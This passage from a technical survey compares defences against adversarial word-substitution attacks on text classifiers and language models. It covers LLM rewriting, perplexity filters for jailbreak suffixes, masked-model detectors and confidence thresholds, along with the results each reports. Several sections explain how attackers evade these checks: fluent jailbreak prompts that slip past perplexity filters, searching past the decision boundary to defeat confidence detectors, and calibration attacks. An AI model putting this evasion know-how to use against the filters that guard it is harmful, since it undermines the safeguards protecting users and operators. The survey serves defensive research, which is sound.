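In *Reformulation is All You Need*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained rewriter with GPT-4o, which paraphrases the text in a neutral style, summarises it, and translates it into another language and back. The classifier labels all three versions, and the system uses the majority label. If all three labels differ, which is possible on AG News but not on datasets with only two labels, the system uses the summary's label.

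The prompts contain no labels and mention neither the categories nor an attack, so GPT-4o cannot steer the text towards a supplied label.

Not everyone can send their texts to an outside company. Jiang and colleagues therefore also collected 10,000 sentences from the internet, had GPT-4o rewrite them, and trained three copies of GPT-2, a small model that runs on the defender's own computers, to imitate the results. They compared both versions with ATINTER:

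| Accuracy (%) | No attack | DeepWordBug | PWWS | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2, BERT** | | | | |
| No defence | 91.70 | 15.52 | 12.27 | 4.69 |
| ATINTER | 90.97 | 26.35 | 24.91 | 24.19 |
| GPT-4o, vote | 92.06 | 89.53 | 81.95 | 79.06 |
| GPT-2, vote | 88.81 | 85.92 | 76.53 | 74.01 |
| **AG News, RoBERTa** | | | | |
| No defence | 94.58 | 32.85 | 41.52 | 17.33 |
| ATINTER | 93.86 | 43.68 | 63.54 | 74.37 |
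| GPT-4o, vote | 92.42 | 87.36 | 90.25 | 86.28 |
| GPT-2, vote | 88.81 | 78.34 | 86.28 | 81.95 |

(The paper's main table has the SST-2 figures under an AG News caption. The labels here follow its appendix.)

These results are much stronger evidence for rewriting than the 81.3% from GPT-3.5, because the method uses only what a defender would have. The gain on SST-2 is especially large given its short sentences, where random masking offered little protection.

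The samples are small, though, probably 277 texts per test, since every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of texts out of 277. If so, the margin of error on the TextFooler results is four or five points either way. Jiang and colleagues highlight that rewriting improved clean accuracy on SST-2 from 91.70% to 92.06%, but in a sample of 277 that is a difference of one text. On AG News, the classifier got six more texts wrong after rewriting.

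The attacks were also static. Jiang and colleagues present their approach as more resilient to attackers who adapt, but they did not test an attack that queries the rewriter. A static attack should have been easier for ATINTER to undo, yet its scores under TextFooler are almost the same here as in its original tests, where the attacker did query the rewriter. Querying may matter less for ATINTER than one would expect, or the two test set-ups may have been more alike than their descriptions suggest.

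Each input needs three calls to GPT-4o and three passes through the classifier. Using GPT-2 instead avoids the outside calls but lowers accuracy on clean texts more, with drops of 2.9 points on SST-2 and 5.8 on AG News. For a system that is rarely attacked, these losses could outweigh the protection.

### Cleaning texts for a classifier that is itself a large model

Some organisations already classify text by prompting a large language model. Attacks work on these classifiers too. One attack, PromptAttack, uses a language model to write the altered texts, and two groups tested cleaning steps against it.

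Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024), in *Large Language Model Sentinel*, describe the task to a second copy of the model and warn it that some inputs may contain an attack. They instruct it to leave natural texts unchanged and to repair altered ones with as few changes as possible, for example by correcting spelling and removing stray symbols. They don't give it the correct label.

*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Without access to the correct label, the model inspects the input's characters, words, sentence structure and overall meaning, in that order. It then returns a verdict on whether the input is adversarial, a cleaned text and a short explanation.

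Both groups protected GPT-3.5. The table gives the attack's success rate, so lower is better. In RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other. The stronger attack gives the attacking model some worked examples.

| Attack success rate (%) | Undefended | Lin and colleagues | ExplainableGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.0 | 23.8 | 40.9 |
| SST-2, stronger attack | 75.2 | 48.9 | 48.6 |
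| RTE | 34.3 | 8.9 | 13.2 |
| RTE, stronger attack | 36.1 | 9.6 | 10.3 |

Elaborate reasoning did not make the cleaning more effective, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that Lin and colleagues' method performs better on SST-2. They stress the explanations instead. In 72.5% of 40 cases, at least one of two annotators would have trusted the defence on similar inputs, compared with 42.5% when the model explained itself without step-by-step reasoning. The defence had succeeded in all 40 cases, so it's unknown whether the explanations would help anyone notice a failure. Guan and colleagues concede that the reasoning takes too long for systems that must answer many requests in real time.

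On IMDB, where a review gives the model far more context, ExplainableGuard lowered the attack's success rate only from 38.7% to 30.1%.

Lin and colleagues' cleaner often missed symbols that the attack had added to the end of a sentence. When they told it to look for such symbols, accuracy against the stronger attack rose from 66.4% to 92.2%, but a defender can write an instruction that specific only after seeing the attack.

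They also let an attacking model alter the cleaned texts again, over five rounds. Accuracy was 96.1% after the first cleaning, fell to 56.3% after the next attack, and recovered to 84.4% after a second cleaning. In later rounds it ranged from 28% to 50% after each attack and from 84% to 91% after each cleaning. A deployed cleaner runs just before classification, so the higher figures are closer to what its users would see. They probably still overstate accuracy against a determined attacker, because the attacking model was not searching for changes that survive the cleaning.

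Neither group reports accuracy on unattacked inputs after cleaning. This is a serious gap because the cleaner has to distinguish attacks from odd phrases the writer intended. In one IMDB example, a mostly positive review ended with "I hate the movie". DeepSeek-Reasoner treated "hate" as an attacker's alteration and changed it to "love". The correction was right in this case, but real reviewers do write contradictory reviews, and such a cleaner would change some of their complaints into praise.

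In a contrasting example from Lin and colleagues, the attack inserted "not" into a sentence calling a film "a charming and often affecting journey", and the cleaner left the word in. The test counted this as a failure, although most human readers would read the altered sentence as negative. This kind of scoring favours a cleaner that changes the meaning of the text it receives.

### Why not let the large model choose the label?

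If GPT-4o can rewrite an altered text accurately, it could presumably label it too. Labeling would also take less computation, because a label is only a word or two of output, whereas a rewrite is often about as long as the input and still has to go through the classifier.

The obvious baseline for these defences is to have the large model label the text itself, but neither Moraffah and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues report it. Their adversarial texts were built to mislead BERT or RoBERTa, and many may not have misled GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o at all. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether rewriting the text adds anything over direct labelling.

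The objection is strongest when the prompt describes the classification task. The language model can then choose a label and write a text to match it, so that the victim classifier largely repeats the model's decision. The change from "hate" to "love" seems to be an example, even though the cleaner had received no label. The objection applies less to Jiang and colleagues' prompts because they don't tell GPT-4o what the text is for.

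Still, one reason to keep the original classifier is that large models also make mistakes under attack. On SST-2, GPT-3.5 labelled 97.7% of clean sentences correctly, but its average accuracy across PromptAttack's variants was 43.0%. *CluCERT* likewise starts from the observation that synonym swaps can mislead large language models. Replacing BERT with GPT-3.5 would defeat some attacks aimed at BERT, but the attacker could then target GPT-3.5.

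A small classifier trained for one task can also be more accurate than a large language model. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 reached about 72% on MNLI, while the BERT classifier that ATINTER protected reached 83.5%, though on a different sample. Models in 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3.5, so this advantage has probably shrunk or disappeared on public benchmarks. It is more likely to remain where an organisation has its own categories and thousands of examples that its staff have labelled.

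The remaining reasons to keep the existing classifier are practical. Other programs may rely on its probabilities, or a regulator may have approved that particular model. If none of these reasons applies, an operator who can afford to run a large model on every input should test it as the classifier before using it as a rewriter.

### Screening prompts by perplexity

Many large language models answer requests instead of assigning labels, so a defence has no original label to restore. The attacker usually wants the model to comply with a request it should refuse. One kind of attack uses an automated search to find a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the end of the request. The string often looks like gibberish, so a simple filter based on perplexity might catch it.

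Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each token a probability based on those before it. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁)).

If a language model assigns every token in a prompt a probability of 1 in 20, the prompt's perplexity is 20. A perplexity filter computes this score for each prompt and blocks prompts that score above a threshold. The language model must output token probabilities, but it can be small and doesn't have to be the model being protected.

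Gibberish has high perplexity because the search picks tokens for their effect on the target model, whether or not they make sense together. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of prompts containing such strings and found extremely high values. They also found that a simple threshold blocked too many legitimate prompts, since ordinary users submit unusual text too. To address this, they used a small classifier that considers both perplexity and prompt length.

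Averaging perplexity over a long prompt can hide a short adversarial string. If 40 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1 in 20 each are followed by ten tokens with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, the perplexity of the last ten is 10,000, but that of the whole prompt is only about 69. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, therefore also tested a filter that scores the prompt in short stretches, so that ordinary text doesn't lower the score of the improbable part.

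Scoring the input in stretches doesn't help against fluent text. Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, not the content of the request, so an attacker who writes normal sentences can avoid the filter. The same weakness limits perplexity as a detector of word swaps. Suppose a 40-token review has a perplexity of 20 and an attacker replaces one token with a synonym a hundred times less probable. If the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises only to 22.4, which is much less than the usual difference between ordinary reviews.

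### Rewriting prompts and training a filter

Jain and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase each prompt before the protected model received it. A paraphrase is unlikely to reproduce a gibberish string token for token, so the string loses its effect. However, the protected model then answers the paraphrase instead of the user's original prompt, and Jain and colleagues found that its answers to ordinary prompts got worse. Paraphrasing also offers less protection against a fluent attack, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the request and any argument the attacker added.

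The rewriting model doesn't always follow its instructions. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a language model told to restore a partly masked text changed unmasked words or refused to reproduce text it judged inappropriate. The researchers had to revise the prompt several times. The final version says that the model's only task is to recover the text and that it must not change unmasked words.

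When the rewriter screens inputs for a chatbot, a refusal does little harm, because the chatbot should probably have declined the request anyway. Refusals are a bigger problem for a toxicity classifier, which has to label offensive comments. If the rewriter refuses to rewrite those comments, the operator needs another way to handle them.

Other designs don't depend on a general-purpose model following instructions. *DiffTextPure* (Chen et al., 2024) purifies prompts with a diffusion method and reports much better resistance across a range of language models, with very little extra computation. The protected model needs no retraining.

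*Disentangling Adversarial Prompts* (Fang and Fang, 2026) includes a small classifier trained on real examples of toxic prompts and prompts written to get round a model's restrictions. The full system cut harmful outputs by more than 85% with negligible effect on the protected model's performance. A trained classifier can recognise fluent attacks that perplexity would miss, because it learns from the content of prompts and not just their predictability. But it is also a text classifier, so an attacker can try to mislead it with the same small wording changes that fool BERT.

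## Using disagreement after reconstruction as an alarm

A reconstructed text can serve as a check on the original instead of replacing it. The defender classifies both and compares the labels. When a language model swaps a word, the label often changes for adversarial texts but usually stays the same for ordinary ones, so a changed label is a reason for suspicion. If nothing looks suspicious, the system returns the original text's label, which protects most clean texts from the damage purification can do.

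A single comparison would be unreliable because a bad refill can also change the label of a clean text, so the detectors below rebuild the text many times.

### Counting the labels that survive

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues introduced MLMD (Masked Language Model-based Detection), which works as follows:

1. Record the label that the victim classifier gives the input.
2. Hide one word and take the *k* words that a masked language model considers most likely in the gap. By default the model is RoBERTa and *k* is three.
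3. Put each suggestion into the gap and classify the resulting *k* texts.
4. Restore the original word and repeat the process for every other word.
5. Compute the share of rebuilt texts that kept the original label, and flag the input if the share is below a threshold.

For a text *x* of *n* words, let *z*(*x*) be its label and *u*ᵢⱼ the text rebuilt with the *j*-th suggestion for the *i*-th word. The score is

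*S*(*x*) = (1/(*nk*)) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[*z*(*u*ᵢⱼ) = *z*(*x*)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't.

The classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive, but rates it as negative when the attack replaces "Perfect" with "Spotless". Suppose the model fills the first gap with "great", "solid" and "poor". The table uses invented counts to show how many of the three rebuilt texts might keep their label for each hidden word.

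| Hidden word | "Perfect…" | "Spotless…" |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 2 | 1 |
| performance | 3 | 2 |
| by | 3 | 3 |
| the | 3 | 3 |
| actor | 3 | 3 |
| Score | 14/15 = 93% | 12/15 = 80% |

With the first word hidden, the two sentences are identical, so they receive the same three refills and labels. Two of those labels are positive, which matches the classifier's original label for "Perfect" but not for "Spotless". A threshold of 90% would narrowly separate the two sentences. In a text this short, a single unlucky refill lowers a clean sentence's score by nearly seven points.

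MLMD needs only the victim classifier's labels, so a customer could run it on a classifier they can access only through a company's interface. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that uses confidence scores. For each rebuilt text, it subtracts the highest score among the other labels from the original label's score. A small trained model then uses these differences to decide whether the input is adversarial. This version did little better than counting labels.

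The main drawback is the number of classifications. The average AG News article has 43 words, so it needs 43 × 3 = 129 extra classifications and 43 passes through the language model. The average IMDB review has 215 words and needs 645 extra classifications. Running the calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

### How well MLMD separates the texts

Zhang and colleagues tested MLMD on AG News, IMDB and SST-2. The victim models were BERT, its smaller relative ALBERT, and two older kinds of neural network, a CNN and an LSTM. The attacks were PWWS, TextFooler, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, which picks the most damaging of five small edits to an important word. Each of the 48 combinations of dataset, model and attack had 500 clean texts and 500 adversarial versions made in static attacks.

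They compared MLMD with two other detectors. WDR tracks how the classifier's output shifts as words are removed. FGWS, from *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* by Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), swaps rare words for common synonyms. The figures below show detection accuracy when BERT is the classifier under attack, measured as the share of the 1,000 texts that the detector correctly labelled as clean or adversarial. Guessing would score 50%.

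| Detection accuracy (%) | FGWS | WDR | MLMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, PWWS | 89.1 | 96.4 | 95.9 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 87.8 | 97.0 | 98.3 |
| AG News, DeepWordBug | – | 90.7 | 93.8 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 89.2 | 94.6 | 94.3 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 88.0 | 94.8 | 94.6 |
| IMDB, DeepWordBug | – | 91.5 | 93.4 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 82.1 | 78.7 | 83.7 |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 76.9 | 79.0 | 90.1 |
| SST-2, DeepWordBug | – | 72.8 | 83.0 |

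On the longer texts, MLMD and WDR perform nearly equally when the victim model is BERT. On IMDB under PWWS, for example, they differ by 0.3 points. Across all 48 combinations, though, WDR did better only three times, always with BERT. MLMD led by up to about 15 points when the victim model was ALBERT.

Like most defences, MLMD did worst on SST-2, where its accuracy fell as low as 77.8% with the LSTM. One of its better SST-2 results, 90.1% for BERT under TextFooler, is uncertain because a later paper from the same group gives 87.4% without explaining the change.

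The researchers chose the threshold using adversarial examples, which is another reason for caution. They took the value with the highest detection accuracy on a mixture of clean and attacked texts, and they do not describe a separate set for this step. Tuning one number on a thousand texts probably inflates the results only slightly. The larger problem is that a defender may not have examples of the attack they will face, and the best threshold for one attack may not suit another.

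The test sets were also half adversarial. Where attacks are rarer, an operator would want a lower threshold to limit false alarms, but would then miss more attacks.

### Masking only the words that matter

Most of MLMD's rebuilt texts contribute little to detection, because the masked word had little influence on the label. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, measured how many words the detector could skip. They ran the full procedure and then discarded every word for which at most one of the three refills had changed the label. This removed at least 70% of the words in every setting they examined, and F1 fell by no more than 0.9 points.

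This calculation saves nothing by itself, since it requires all the classifications first. GradMLMD, the detector they built from it, uses gradients to guess which words to keep. For each word it computes

*I*ₜ = ‖∇ L(*f*(*x*), *z*(*x*))‖,

where L is the classifier's loss for the label it has just predicted, and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the embedding of word *t*. A large value means that a small shift in the word's embedding would change the prediction a lot. One backward pass through the classifier gives the values for all words. GradMLMD then masks only the 30% with the largest values and counts the rest as unchanged.

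For the 43-word article, this leaves 13 words and 39 extra classifications instead of 129. The 215-word review needs 195 instead of 645. Taking one refill per word instead of three would reduce the article's total to 13, and the researchers found that detection performance dropped only slightly at that setting.

The gradients agreed fairly well with the full calculation, which on average also discarded 86% of the words they marked as skippable. But a random selection would have scored at least 70%, because at least that share of all the words was skippable.

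The saving reduced accuracy only slightly. GradMLMD's F1 was usually within half a point of MLMD's, though it dropped more noticeably in five of the 48 combinations. On AG News with BERT under TextFooler, GradMLMD's detection accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 98.3% for MLMD. The main drawback is that computing gradients requires the victim model's parameters, so a customer who can only query the model through an interface can use MLMD but not GradMLMD.

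Results from a related detector suggest that even fewer words may be enough. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, also mask important words one at a time, but they measure how far each mask moves the embedding of the whole text instead of refilling the gaps or counting labels. A small network trained on clean and adversarial examples then classifies the pattern. Masking five words gave more than 98% of the performance of masking 50.

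### Random synonyms and a vote

Reconstruction doesn't require a language model. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, use lists of synonyms instead:

1. Make 25 copies of the text.
2. In each copy, pick 60% of the words at random, or 80% for long reviews, leaving out very common words such as "the".
3. Replace each chosen word with a random synonym, taken from WordNet or from its neighbours in a set of embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together.
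4. Run the classifier on every copy and add up its raw scores for each label.
5. If the label with the highest total differs from the label of the input, flag the input and return the new label.

If *x*₁ to *x*₂₅ are the copies and *f* gives the classifier's raw scores, the voted label is arg max Σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ). The system always returns this label, which matches the classifier's label for the original input when there is no alarm. Randomized Substitution and Vote is therefore a purifier as well as a detector.

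Its rule has no threshold to tune, and the number of classifications doesn't grow with the length of the text. A long IMDB review needs 25 classifications, compared with 645 for MLMD.

Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 texts from each of three datasets, with five synonym attacks. The third dataset, Yahoo! Answers, consists of questions sorted into ten topics. The table shows results for TextFooler attacks on BERT. Accuracy there is the share of texts that received the correct label after any correction, so it is not comparable with MLMD's detection accuracy.

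| | AG News | IMDB | Yahoo! Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, undefended (%) | 94.9 | 91.9 | 76.7 |
| Clean accuracy, defended (%) | 94.6 | 92.1 | 75.8 |
| Attacked, undefended (%) | 61.3 | 9.5 | 17.9 |
| Attacked, FGWS (%) | 89.2 | 83.0 | 66.0 |
| Attacked, Randomized Substitution and Vote (%) | 92.5 | 89.1 | 71.6 |
| Detection F1 (%) | 96.2 | 97.2 | 94.1 |

Accuracy under attack came within about four points of clean accuracy on all three datasets. But these results are static, and the attack on AG News was fairly weak. It left undefended BERT with 61.3% accuracy, whereas TextFooler cut BERT to 32.8% in Li, Song and Qiu's tests with 12 candidates per word. Wang and colleagues also ran a defence-aware test on AG News, but did not try SST-2.

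They attribute the method's success to interaction between words. An attack chooses each substitute to work with those already in place, so random replacements should break up the combination. In a preliminary experiment on AG News with a CNN, they replaced 40% of the words with an "unknown word" marker. This left accuracy on clean texts above 90% and restored the correct label for about half of the adversarial texts, fewer than random synonyms restored.

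One of their examples is a news item about a security flaw in web browsers. TextFooler had changed the classifier's prediction from "science and technology" with 99.0% confidence to "world news" with 54.2% confidence. The random synonyms did not restore the original wording, and some made the text worse, as in "a security flaw that blue users at risk". Even so, the vote gave the correct label with 93.6% confidence.

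### Does refilling return the text to the manifold?

Zhang and colleagues instead explain MLMD in terms of a manifold, the limited region of the space of possible texts that natural texts occupy. In their account, an attack pushes a text off the manifold. A masked language model has learned from natural text, so the words it fills in pull the text back to the manifold, where the classifier is reliable. A clean text is already on the manifold, so it keeps its label.

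Closeness to the decision boundary would produce the same scores. If a text is just past the boundary, almost any change may restore the right label, whether or not it makes the text more natural. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why TextFooler's examples are so easy to catch.

MLMD's figures suggest that closeness to the classifier's decision boundary explains much of the detection. MLMD refills one word at a time, so if the attacker changed several words, each rebuilt text still contains all or all but one of them. It is hard to see how that could put the text back among natural ones, and refilling a word the attacker never changed should achieve even less.

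Yet such refills appear to change labels often. For AG News with BERT under TextFooler, Zhang and colleagues report that none of their three refills changed the label for 46% of words, so at least one did for the other 54%. (The 46% is the lower of the shares for clean and attacked texts, almost certainly the one for attacked texts.) In the browser example, TextFooler had replaced nine of 35 words, or 26%. If that is typical, the attacker had left unchanged at least half of the words whose refills changed the label.

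A more direct test of whether MLMD needs the language model to restore natural text is to leave the masks in place and skip the refilling. If refilling were essential, detection accuracy should drop sharply. On AG News with BERT, accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 96.1% under TextFooler, and it fell from 93.8% to 89.3% under DeepWordBug.

The researchers interpret these losses as evidence for the manifold account. Refilling clearly helps, and it also improved GRADMASK, an earlier detector that masks several words at once. But a simpler explanation is that a mask disturbs clean texts more than a plausible word does, so refilling reduces false alarms. Random synonyms also fit the manifold account poorly, since "blue users at risk" is no closer to natural English than the text it came from.

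Tuck and Verma favour the boundary explanation. In their tests, masking a word moved an adversarial text's embedding 1.93 times as far as a clean text's when they chose words by gradient, and 1.88 times as far when they chose at random. The whole text seems unstable, not just its most influential words. However, they masked 20 words per text, about half of a typical news item, so even a random selection would include many of the attacker's changes.

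Far-boundary adversarial examples, which the victim model mislabels with high confidence, could help distinguish between the explanations. MLMD should miss many of these if it depends on attacks stopping early, but it should still catch them if it detects departures from natural text, because the extra substitutions don't make the text more natural. Neither paper on MLMD reports this test.

The closest substitute comes from Yin and colleagues. They masked random words in each text, without filling them back in, and scored the text by how much confidence in the original label fell on average. They made far-boundary examples by continuing TextFooler's search until the wrong label reached 90% confidence, or 70% on SNLI. The figures are true positive rates at a 10% false positive rate.

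| Share of attacks caught (%) | AG News | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone, ordinary attack | 95.2 | 64.0 | 56.7 |
| Confidence alone, far-boundary attack | 82.0 | 31.2 | 26.8 |
| Random masking, ordinary attack | 98.9 | 60.6 | 59.6 |
| Random masking, far-boundary attack | 97.2 | 55.4 | 31.6 |

On AG News and SST-2, masking still detected most of the attacks it had caught before, so it picks up more than low confidence. On SNLI, it missed almost half of them. Yin and colleagues suspect that random masks are too crude for sentence pairs, where the relation between the two sentences matters.

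The AG News result doesn't establish the manifold account either. Confidence is an imperfect measure of distance from the boundary, and changing one word may still flip a label assigned with 95% confidence, as "Perfect" and "Spotless" showed. An attacker who raises the confidence may leave the label just as easy to flip.

A better experiment would match adversarial texts with clean texts of equal confidence and compare their MLMD scores. Equal scores would mean that the detector finds borderline texts, whether or not they are adversarial. Lower scores for the adversarial texts would show that something besides confidence sets them apart. A second test could use clean texts with odd but genuine wording that the classifier labels with high confidence. MLMD should flag many of these if the manifold account is right, but not if the boundary account is right.

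Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows about MLMD would have to fool the classifier while staying on the manifold of natural text, which should be difficult or even impossible. They did not test such an attacker. If MLMD mainly detects texts near the classifier's decision boundary, the attacker can evade it more easily by substituting more words until the wrong label remains after the refills.

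## Flagging inputs on which the classifier is unsure

Most attacks stop just past the decision boundary, so the classifier tends to give the wrong label a low probability. A defender can flag inputs whose predicted label has a low probability, without needing a second model, extra passes through the classifier or examples of attacks.

### Confidence as a detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this score for two other purposes: catching a classifier's mistakes and catching inputs unlike its training data. They left adversarial examples to separate work. The score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the classifier's top label. If *l*ᵢ is the classifier's raw score for label *i*,

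MSP(*x*) = max over *c* of exp(*l*_c) / Σᵢ exp(*l*ᵢ).

With two labels, the MSP depends only on the gap between the raw scores, because the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a clean review 3.2 for positive and 0.2 for negative. The gap is 3.0 and the MSP is 95.3%. An attacked version gets 0.7 for positive and 1.1 for negative, so the label changes to negative, the gap shrinks to 0.4 and the MSP falls to 59.9%.

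To set a threshold, the defender runs the classifier on clean texts outside its training data. For a 10% false positive rate, the defender chooses the threshold that 10% of those texts' MSPs fall below. If that threshold is 85%, the detector flags the attacked review and passes the clean one.

The choice of clean texts can greatly affect the false positive rate. Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, fixed the share of attacks caught at 90% and drew the clean texts several times at random. For two attacks on IMDB, the false positive rate varied by more than 30 points between draws. Their detectors use embeddings, so the variation for MSP may differ, but an operator should still check a threshold on a fresh sample.

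*Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) tested MSP on the adversarial examples that Yoo and colleagues released. BERT's confidence was close to 100% on most clean texts but ranged from the minimum possible to 100% on adversarial ones. The last row of the table is for a version of TextFooler with stricter limits on changes of meaning.

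| AUC of MSP (%), BERT | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 98 | 97 | 90 |
| PWWS | 98 | 94 | 88 |
| BAE | 97 | 89 | 75 |
| TextFooler, stricter | 82 | 88 | 85 |

The stricter attack produced only 172 usable examples on AG News and 40 on SST-2, so those two figures are rough. The 82% on IMDB comes from 500 examples and is a real weakness. On the same attack, Yoo and colleagues report an AUC of 98.7% for their detector, RDE, which measures how unusual a text's embedding is compared with those of the training texts.

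### Hard and unfamiliar texts

Low confidence has causes other than an attack. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests on clean text, MSP separated a classifier's correct answers from its mistakes with an AUC of 82% on IMDB and 89% on messages from 15 online newsgroups. Many of an MSP detector's false alarms will therefore be texts that are hard to classify, such as mixed reviews.

These alarms are useful if a person checks the flagged texts, because that person can also correct the classifier's ordinary mistakes. They are more of a problem if the operator discards every flagged text. A company that filtered customer survey responses this way would lose many of the lukewarm opinions and keep the emphatic ones. A rise in alarms would also not show that anyone was attacking the system, since customers may have started to write about something new.

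Chiang and Lee took their clean texts from the originals of attacked texts, and the classifier had labelled all of these originals correctly. Leaving out the clean texts it got wrong should make MSP look better. But attacks had changed the classifier's label for most of the originals, so they probably include more borderline cases than a random sample would, which would make MSP look worse. It's hard to tell which effect is larger.

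MSP is less consistent at flagging texts from an unfamiliar source. Hendrycks and Gimpel ran a classifier trained on IMDB reviews on product reviews and on snippets by professional film critics, and MSP told these apart from IMDB reviews with AUCs of 95% and 94%. But when they trained a program to mark parts of speech in newspaper text and ran it on blogs, its average confidence on the blogs was 93%, and MSP told them apart from newspaper text with an AUC of only 61%. They warn against treating the softmax probability as a direct measure of confidence, noting that one of their image classifiers gave random noise an average probability of 91%.

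BERT has the same problem. Chiang and Lee found that a classifier of news topics was often very confident about sentences from film reviews, although none of its four topics fitted them. With other pairs of datasets, confidence on the unfamiliar texts was much lower. An operator therefore cannot tell from an MSP alarm whether a text is adversarial, difficult or from the wrong source, and the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the text belongs to the task.

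Chiang and Lee handle the unfamiliar texts separately. They found that texts from other datasets already had unusual embeddings in the first of BERT's twelve layers, while adversarial examples looked ordinary until about the tenth. Their system therefore uses the second-layer embedding to set aside unfamiliar texts and applies MSP to the rest.

They set each threshold so that 5% of clean texts fell below it, then used the system to sort texts into clean, adversarial and unfamiliar. Against TextFooler, it sorted 83% to 91% of texts correctly for the IMDB classifier and 75% to 82% for the AG News classifier. Against BAE on AG News, it sorted only 53% to 63% correctly, compared with 33% for guessing.

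### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the texts it labels with 80% confidence, it should get 80% right. In symbols, if *ĉ* is the predicted label and *c\** the true one,

P(*ĉ* = *c\** | confidence = *p*) = *p* for every *p* from 0 to 1.

Modern classifiers often fail this test, usually because they are too confident. Better calibration does not necessarily make a classifier a better MSP detector. A common way to adjust calibration is to divide all the raw scores by a number *T*, the temperature, before computing the softmax. With *T* = 0.1, the gaps of 3.0 and 0.4 in the example above become 30 and 4, and the MSPs become almost exactly 100% and 98.2%, so the attacked review still has the lower MSP.

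With two labels, changing the temperature never changes how MSP ranks texts, so AUC and TPR at 10% FPR stay the same. With three or more labels, the ranking can change. Poor calibration mainly hurts an operator who picks a round number such as 90% as the threshold instead of using clean data to set it.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that extreme temperatures do affect the attack. They tested a classifier built on the language model DeBERTa on a set of short film reviews. Its average confidence was 97.1% on clean texts and 86.0% on texts altered by PWWS. They then lowered the temperature until these averages were 99.98% and 99.95%. No predicted label changed, so clean accuracy stayed at 89.0%, but accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%.

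TextFooler chooses words by how much they lower confidence, and here confidence hardly moved. Gietz and Kalita's winner-takes-all vote impeded the search in the same way. An attacker can get around this by applying their own temperature to the scores. Raina and colleagues found that optimising this temperature removed practically all of the apparent gain. They also found that some adversarial training methods make a classifier this overconfident by accident. A defender who adds MSP to such a classifier has to tell apart scores that differ by hundredths of a percentage point, and an interface that rounds its scores would hide those differences.

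The classifier's average confidence of 86.0% on adversarial text is fairly high, contrary to a common assumption. MSP works on ordinary attacks largely because confidence on clean text is even higher.

An attacker may also change a model's confidence without changing its prediction. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that make a model too confident and others that make it not confident enough. The second kind could make an MSP detector flag so many correctly labelled texts that reviewers give up.

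### Far-boundary adversarial examples

The obvious way to evade MSP is to keep searching after the label has changed. Yin and colleagues first checked whether detectors depend on attackers stopping once the label changes. For each text, they took the difference between the classifier's two highest probabilities, which is small near the decision boundary. RDE caught the adversarial examples with small differences and tended to miss those with large ones, even though it does not use the probabilities.

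They then added a condition to the definition of an adversarial example. A far-boundary example *x\** must satisfy

*f*(*x\**) ≠ *f*(*x*), *p*(*f*(*x\**) | *x\**) ≥ ε, and *C*ᵢ(*x*, *x\**) = 1 for every *i*.

The middle condition requires the classifier's probability for the wrong label to be at least ε. Setting ε to 0.9 in general and 0.7 for SNLI gives the adversarial examples about the same average confidence as clean texts.

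In one example, a news item reports that Cisco will invest in a research centre over "the next five years". The ordinary attack replaced "company" with "firm" and stopped with the classifier 63% sure of a wrong topic. The far-boundary attack used different substitutes, including "mentioned" for "announced" and "decades" for "years", and raised that figure to 95%. In another item, replacing only "Game" with "play" made the classifier 90% sure of a wrong topic.

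An attacker who wants confident errors needs only slightly more queries and gives up only a few successes. With TextFooler on SST-2, the average number of queries rose from 95 to 108, and BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 4.5% to 6.5%. On AG News, queries rose from 334 to 366 and accuracy from 17.7% to 22.0%.

A longer search might also damage the text. Yin and colleagues checked this on SST-2 and Yelp, with 50 examples from each of three attacks. The relative increase in errors over the original text, as measured by a grammar checker, rose only slightly, from 1.117 to 1.129 on SST-2 and from 1.209 to 1.233 on Yelp. Three crowd workers rated each example from 1 to 5 on how well the change preserved the meaning. The average fell from 3.96 to 3.90 on SST-2 and from 4.11 to 4.08 on Yelp.

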